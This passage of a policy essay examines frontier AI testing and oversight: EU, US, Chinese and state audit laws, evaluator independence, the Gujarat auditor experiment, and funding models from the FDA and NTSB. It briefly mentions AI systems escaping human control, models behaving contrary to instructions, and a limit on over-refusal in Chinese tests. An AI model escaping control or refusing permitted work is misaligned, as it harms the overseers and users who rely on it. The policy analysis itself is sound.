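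Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. Three months after the powers took effect, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to test a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the system, because without it the office can't judge whether a company is meeting its obligations. The slow start is therefore understandable, but developers now replace their leading models every few months, so an evaluation that begins only after two rounds of letters may examine a model that few people still use.

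### Bills in the US Congress

The strictest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and parameters on request.

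The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) prohibits release by a developer that has not taken part in the programme or has withheld information, but it does not set safety criteria that a model must meet. A developer could apparently cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) therefore overstates the bill when it describes it as prohibiting release until a model meets safety criteria.

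The minimum penalty is $1 million for each day of violation. A developer earning $1 billion a month from a model, or about $33 million a day, could easily afford the minimum, though a court could impose more.

The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence. The department would have 360 days after the bill became law to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences. It would also have to prepare options, including nationalisation, in case an AI system seemed likely to surpass human abilities and escape control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

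Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the largest risks, even as the White House warned that regulation could slow innovation. But the Senate sent the bill to the commerce committee the day it was introduced, and nothing more had happened by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, addresses discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It would require developers to evaluate those systems before use. The Congressional Research Service still listed the bill as proposed legislation in July 2026, and also mentioned a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027,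 when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### China's checks before release

China already requires checks on many AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This includes most public chatbots.

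TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, sets out how to do the assessment. Companies put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer. A national standard based on these requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

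The limit on refusals is a good idea for any country, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. But the Chinese assessment mainly measures whether a chatbot says things the government objects to, starting with calls to overthrow the state. The government can set a numerical pass mark because it decides which answers are acceptable. The assessment shows much less about whether a model could attack a computer network. The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

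### The comparison with medicines

Supporters of compulsory approval often compare AI models with medicines. An American company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. It usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients and finally on up to several thousand. The FDA then weighs the benefits against the side effects.

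The FDA can do this because the company names the illness the drug is for. Officials may accept severe nausea from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use, so officials would have to weigh all its benefits against all its harms. If the model prevented 300 deaths a year in hospitals and contributed to 50 elsewhere, a ban would cause a net increase of 250 deaths a year, but approval would not prevent the 50.

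Officials could approve particular uses instead, as medical regulators already do with software that helps diagnose disease. That could protect patients from a bad diagnostic tool, but it would do little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack won't apply for approval.

Specialists also have no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, whereas a drug trial can count deaths or measure blood pressure. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500.

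This doesn't rule out compulsory testing, because drug regulation also began before scientists had good measures. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that their drugs were safe, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. The British trial of streptomycin that made randomised comparisons famous came ten years later, and Congress did not require well-controlled trials of effectiveness until 1962. But the regulator had an easier problem in 1938, because a chemist could find the poison in the elixir. This history is a better argument for a programme that gathers evidence first, like the one Hawley and Blumenthal propose, than for a licence based on today's tests.

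### Compulsory audits in Illinois

A government that can't hire enough testers can leave the work to private firms and regulate those firms. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

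California and New York already require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that these developers must describe their own policy but don't have to undergo an audit.

The auditors in Illinois will mainly check paperwork and internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework.

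The developer writes that framework and chooses its thresholds. If one company stops a release when its model can complete half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and another stops only at 95 per cent, both can pass the audit. The law still has some value because it makes it harder for a company to secretly ignore its public promises of caution.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make the auditor's conclusions harder to check later.

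Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But the law exempts any full copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one. They should have given officials the right to request the full version, since the redacted parts may contain the most serious findings.

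Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be at least 3 per cent.

### Approved auditors in California

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first, which requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have procedures for removing those that prove dishonest or incompetent. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence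 Safety Risks* calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework".

Companies do not have to use these organisations, but the law gives them a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a developer faced a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 million, and an audit cut that chance by a quarter, the audit would be worth $2.5 million to it. A court might give the audit much less weight than that.

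The second bill creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final bill mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

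Under an earlier version of SB 813, a state commission would have written both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards for AI systems, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law has no commission. Organisations that apply for approval propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether those organisations are competent.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. The chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid audits, but its objection has merit, because if each approved organisation uses its own methods, a developer can look for the one whose methods suit its model. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition took the opposite view and compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses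 rely on. Accountants had to develop their standards too, and a register at least lets the state see who is doing the audits. MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits.

### Auditors and evaluators by promise

The White House Accord of September 2026 promises outside reviews that no law requires. The heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. El Cronista reports that nothing published by early October gave the US president's AI task force a role in enforcing it. The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, who once ran the American financial markets regulator, has pointed to how financial regulators developed risk models with banks.

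Like the Illinois law, the accord appears to let each company choose its own outside auditor, and no official can penalise a company for picking a weak one.

Some developers have offered a more demanding arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Anthropic committed itself to it without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

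An evaluator inside the company could notice problems that arise before a model is finished, as in the Hugging Face attack. But the company can end the arrangement at any time, and evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may come to share their views. The pledges would be more convincing if evaluators could report to a public body without the company's permission, and if the company had to explain publicly why it had dismissed an evaluator.

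### The company as customer

The main weakness of private testing is that the tested company often chooses and pays the tester. Illinois and California both forbid companies from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. Illinois also forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

The developer can still hire a different auditor next year. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years has $18 million of future income at stake in its first report. This gives it a reason to please the developer, even if the developer never threatens to leave.

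Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had the same problem. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. It also created a public board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

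Defenders of the arrangement say that an auditor depends on its reputation and will lose clients if people discover that its reports are false. That works only if people are likely to find out. If an AI auditor misses a fault that would cause a disaster once in twenty years, it can earn fees for a long time before anybody notices.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat already required many factories to have annual environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

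The researchers took 473 factories and chose about half of them at random for a new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose its own.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements agreed with the engineers' checks.

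The other factories kept the old system. The researchers sent engineers to measure pollution at those factories too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with more reliable figures.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had therefore missed or hidden nearly nine in ten violations. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

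Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly in the factories where the rules had changed. They could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to, so incompetence can't explain most of the false reports.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. This matters because accurate reports would have done little for people living nearby if the factories had ignored them.

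The researchers can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. Reporting became more accurate after the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but auditors had also had a year to get used to the repeat checks. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller benefit.

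### Applying the result to AI

A state could pay for AI audits in the same way. For example, six developers could each pay $5 million a year into a public fund, for a total of $30 million a year. A public body could then assign each developer an auditor, pay the auditor a fixed fee and spend part of the money on a second team to repeat some of the tests. The developers would still bear the cost, but they would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly.

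The EU's system is closer to this than the American laws are. The Commission appoints the outside experts who carry out evaluations for it. It must consider whether an expert shares owners or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the past year or longer. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The rules don't require random assignment or repeat tests, though the Commission could add both.

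Pollution is easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the two readings. Two competent AI evaluators may get different scores from the same model because one worked harder to elicit its capabilities, so a disagreement would not prove that either was dishonest. Repeat checks would work best for tests with fixed tasks and token budgets, and worst for the judgement Illinois asks for, which is whether a developer has "substantially complied".

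There may also be too few qualified auditors. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, random assignment would give a developer the same firm two years in a row a third of the time. Each firm would probably do other work for AI companies, and a developer would have good reason to withhold its secrets from a firm that also worked for a rival. A government might have to pay for auditor training and secure facilities before it could assign auditors at random.

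The factories in Gujarat also had a legal limit to meet and a regulator that could punish them. An honest audit of an AI developer may change much less if the developer has broken no rule and faces a penalty of $1 million. Paying auditors centrally would make their reports more trustworthy, but a government would still need to decide what developers must do when a report is bad.

### Research centres as a second check

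The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that certain research centres check the classified assessments under Executive Order 14409. These centres are private or university organisations that work almost entirely on contract for federal agencies. The proposal names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. The Defense Department would designate the centres as outside assessors, and cleared officials would still make the final decision about each model.

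The centres have the secure buildings and technical staff the work requires. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. This avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, but expects this to be manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

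The centres would depend on the government instead. If the NSA wrote a faulty benchmark, a centre that relied on defence contracts might hesitate to say so, especially in a secret report that only its customer would read. It could still find technical mistakes that officials would be glad to correct, such as wrong answer keys. To report a finding that embarrassed the agency, the centre would need protection, such as a contract that the agency couldn't cancel because of the result and a right to send its report to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

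## Money, staff and independence of public evaluators

A public evaluator doesn't need developers as customers, but politicians decide how much money it gets, who leads it and sometimes what it may publish. Its findings deserve more trust when it meets five conditions:

- Secure money means enough income to do the work, promised for several years, from a source that can't cut it off after an unwelcome result.
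- Skilled staff can find out what a model is really able to do, and notice when a test has gone wrong.
- A legal basis is a law that states the evaluator's tasks, so that a minister can't change or end them with a memo.
- The right to publish lets evaluators release findings without political approval, under rules on secrecy that everyone knows beforehand.
- Distance from ministers and companies means that neither can alter a finding or punish the people who made it.

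In 2026 the US centre had skilled testers but little money, no law of its own and, from June, little freedom to publish.

### The budget

Estimates of the US centre's budget differ because of a loan. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, adding to the $10 million from Congress half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for better government computer systems. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that total. UK AISI's budget of £66 million (about $88 million) is 8.8 times the lower US figure and 5.9 times the higher one, so the two comparisons are roughly consistent.

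The larger American figure is less secure. If nothing replaces the loan, the centre's income will fall by a third, which makes it risky to hire permanent staff or sign a long contract for chips.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, according to Transformer. It still has up to twice as much money per employee, which leaves more for computing. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. This suggests that the extra money helps but doesn't prove it, because the US centre may have reported its findings in confidence and developers choose what to publish.

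The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June 2026, would raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from going above that amount. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI has. Neither bill would guarantee the money, because Congress has to vote separately on what an agency can spend.

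### Hiring from the companies

Public evaluators can't match what companies pay. In 2025 UK AISI advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and most American civil servants on the general pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000. Senior researchers at leading AI companies can earn several times as much.

Even so, the US centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. People who have trained frontier models know how to get the best performance out of them and are harder to fool with flattering results.

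The same background can create a conflict of interest. A tester may have friends at her old company, hope to return to it or still own its shares. If she held $2 million of shares and an unfavourable report cut their value by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000, at least half a year's pay.

American law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules generally bar new officials from matters involving a former employer for a year. The centre can therefore hire someone from Anthropic and have a colleague test Anthropic's models. This is harder in a small team. If 5 of 20 testers had worked for the same developer, the centre would be unable to use a quarter of its testers whenever it examined that developer's models.

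In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration.

The removal looks more like hostility to Anthropic than a policy on conflicts of interest. It may be reasonable to hold directors to a stricter rule than researchers, since a director oversees every test. But nobody published such a rule, and Christiano, who had once worked for a rival of Anthropic, kept his post. The removal also gives other specialists at companies out of favour a reason not to apply.

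Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A Commerce Department official said the appointment was interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November. An acting head who also has to run NIST is badly placed to defend a report that the White House dislikes.

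### A role without a law

The centre's authority comes from the administration. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated it as the industry's main point of contact for testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks. A later secretary or president could withdraw both without asking Congress. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to read the centre's findings or act on them.

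This weakness showed in June 2026. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. According to NDTV, the White House launched Gold Eagle in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities and did not name the centre among the participants.

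The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's present role into law. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. One reason for moving it is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding faults in American products.

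The centre's own aims conflict in the same way. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as including support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI" across the economy and the adoption of American AI abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate body.

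Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can have influence without legal powers over companies. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence within its government than the US centre has, partly because it works closely with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. This influence depends on ministers continuing to value its advice, and a law would better protect the institute if they stopped.

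The next US Congress may be more willing to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 and that incoming committee leaders have promised more oversight of AI companies. Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. But Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes.

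### When and why publication stopped

Officials began to restrict the centre's public work before the executive order of 2 June. By the afternoon of 11 May, the Commerce Department's six-day-old announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI was no longer on its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation.

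Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that, within about a week of the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The sources also said that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement. The centre continued to test models internally. The Journal's article appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

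Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over the tests. They also complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her statement did not explain the halt.

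Some results still appeared despite the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. Both models are Chinese. The DualChem results followed in October. The public therefore seems to have lost mainly the centre's own findings about American models.

Security could justify some of this difference. The centre can test a downloaded Chinese model without using anyone's secrets, but a report on an unreleased American model could reveal confidential information or a way past the model's safeguards. Officials could still leave out those details and publish the rest, as UK AISI does. The reason the Journal's sources gave was also temporary. The administration finished the testing framework by early August, but in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing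 its research. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Suppose the centre tests ten American models and finds serious faults in four. If officials block three of the four unfavourable reports, only one of the seven published reports will show serious faults, a rate of 14 per cent instead of 40 per cent. Readers who suspect this will have less reason to believe the favourable reports.

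The administration has also resisted disclosure in court. It agreed in September to give Protect Democracy records about the testing framework, but Cairncross's office then refused to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A law requiring publication would help, but officials can disobey it. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must by law post online the annual reports it sends to Congress. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, August 2026) reported that the office had removed them from public view and that reading them now required a Defense Department access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. The office had already lost about 74 per cent of its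 staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget after a cost-cutting memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Evaluators with a right to publish also need someone to enforce it, such as a court or the congressional committees that control the budget.

### Closer to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, so the evidence for the new arrangement is good but unofficial. CNA had reported in October that officials from the agency would move to the White House.

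Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to President Trump.

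There is some case for keeping the centre close to power, because it had little influence when it was further away. UK AISI is close to power too. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet the institute continues to publish results that embarrass developers. An evaluator can therefore advise a head of government and still speak publicly, if its superiors don't block its reports. Superiors in Washington had already blocked some reports before the new arrangement began.

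Moving closer to this White House also brings the centre closer to the AI industry. The investor David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were still advising President Trump on AI in October, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose models the centre tests, so Nvidia could lose sales if strict testing delayed new models. There was no sign by 8 November that the move had brought the centre more money.

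Much now depends on the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None is from the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

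The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will also review how agencies learn about breaches, jailbreaks and other failures.

Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but he has run a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his tenure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Scott Kupor, the personnel director, could also be useful, since his office oversees many of the hiring and pay rules that make it hard to recruit specialists. The most important recommendation for the centre would be about who tests models and who may publish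 the results.

### Fees from drug companies

A government that doesn't want to spend more on an evaluator could charge the companies whose AI systems it tests. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. In fiscal 2025 a company paid about $4.3 million for the review of a new drug application with clinical data. In return, the FDA aims to finish most reviews by a deadline. It negotiates these goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

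The fees made reviews faster. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the FDA had increased its reviewers by 77 per cent in the first eight years of the fees. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The same audit found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, about 3.1 per cent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is about one drug, so this is very little evidence that the fees made the FDA careless.

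Deadlines may be a greater danger than an evaluator's source of funding. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, AI evaluators with 30 days to review a model may also settle their doubts too quickly as the deadline approaches.

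For the first ten years of the fee law, the FDA also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs it had already approved. An AI fee that paid only for pre-release tests would make it easier to neglect models already in use.

Fees would be riskier for the US centre than for the FDA because AI testing is voluntary. A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, but a developer that disliked the centre's findings could stop paying and leave. Suppose six developers each paid $10 million a year and Congress continued to provide $10 million. The centre would have $70 million, but each developer could threaten to withdraw a seventh of it. The centre would then have much the same reason to please developers as an auditor they hire directly.

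A compulsory levy on every large developer would remove that threat. The government would also have to stop the levy from replacing public money. The drug law addresses this by letting the FDA collect fees only if public spending on drug review stays above a minimum.

### The accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, but it can't make rules or fine anyone. When Congress created it in 1967, the board depended on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support, although it sometimes had to criticise that department's agencies. In 1974 Congress separated the two, writing in the law that such an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

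The Senate confirms the board's five members for five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. When the board sends a budget request to the president, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, so the White House can't cut the request before Congress sees it. The transport secretary has 90 days to reply to the board's recommendations. The board also has about $140 million a year, far more than the US centre.

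This independence lets the board criticise the government quickly. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the NTSB publicly described the layout of helicopter routes there as an "intolerable risk" and urged the Federal Aviation Administration to restrict one of them, which it did within days.

The board also has a good way of using company experts. Manufacturers and airlines send engineers to help it gather facts, but the board's own staff analyse the cause and its members vote on the conclusion. An AI evaluator could similarly have a developer's engineers help it run the model properly but give them no part in writing the findings.

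Even strong legal protection from dismissal can't guarantee independence. US law allows the president to remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued. A director of the US centre would have had no comparable legal protection.

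The public may never learn that the US centre has tested a model, whereas people usually know about a plane crash before the NTSB starts work, so they notice if no report follows. A law could require the centre to list every evaluation it finishes, with the model's name and the date, and to publish the findings within 90 days or explain why it is withholding them. If some findings had to stay secret, the centre could send them to the congressional intelligence committees.
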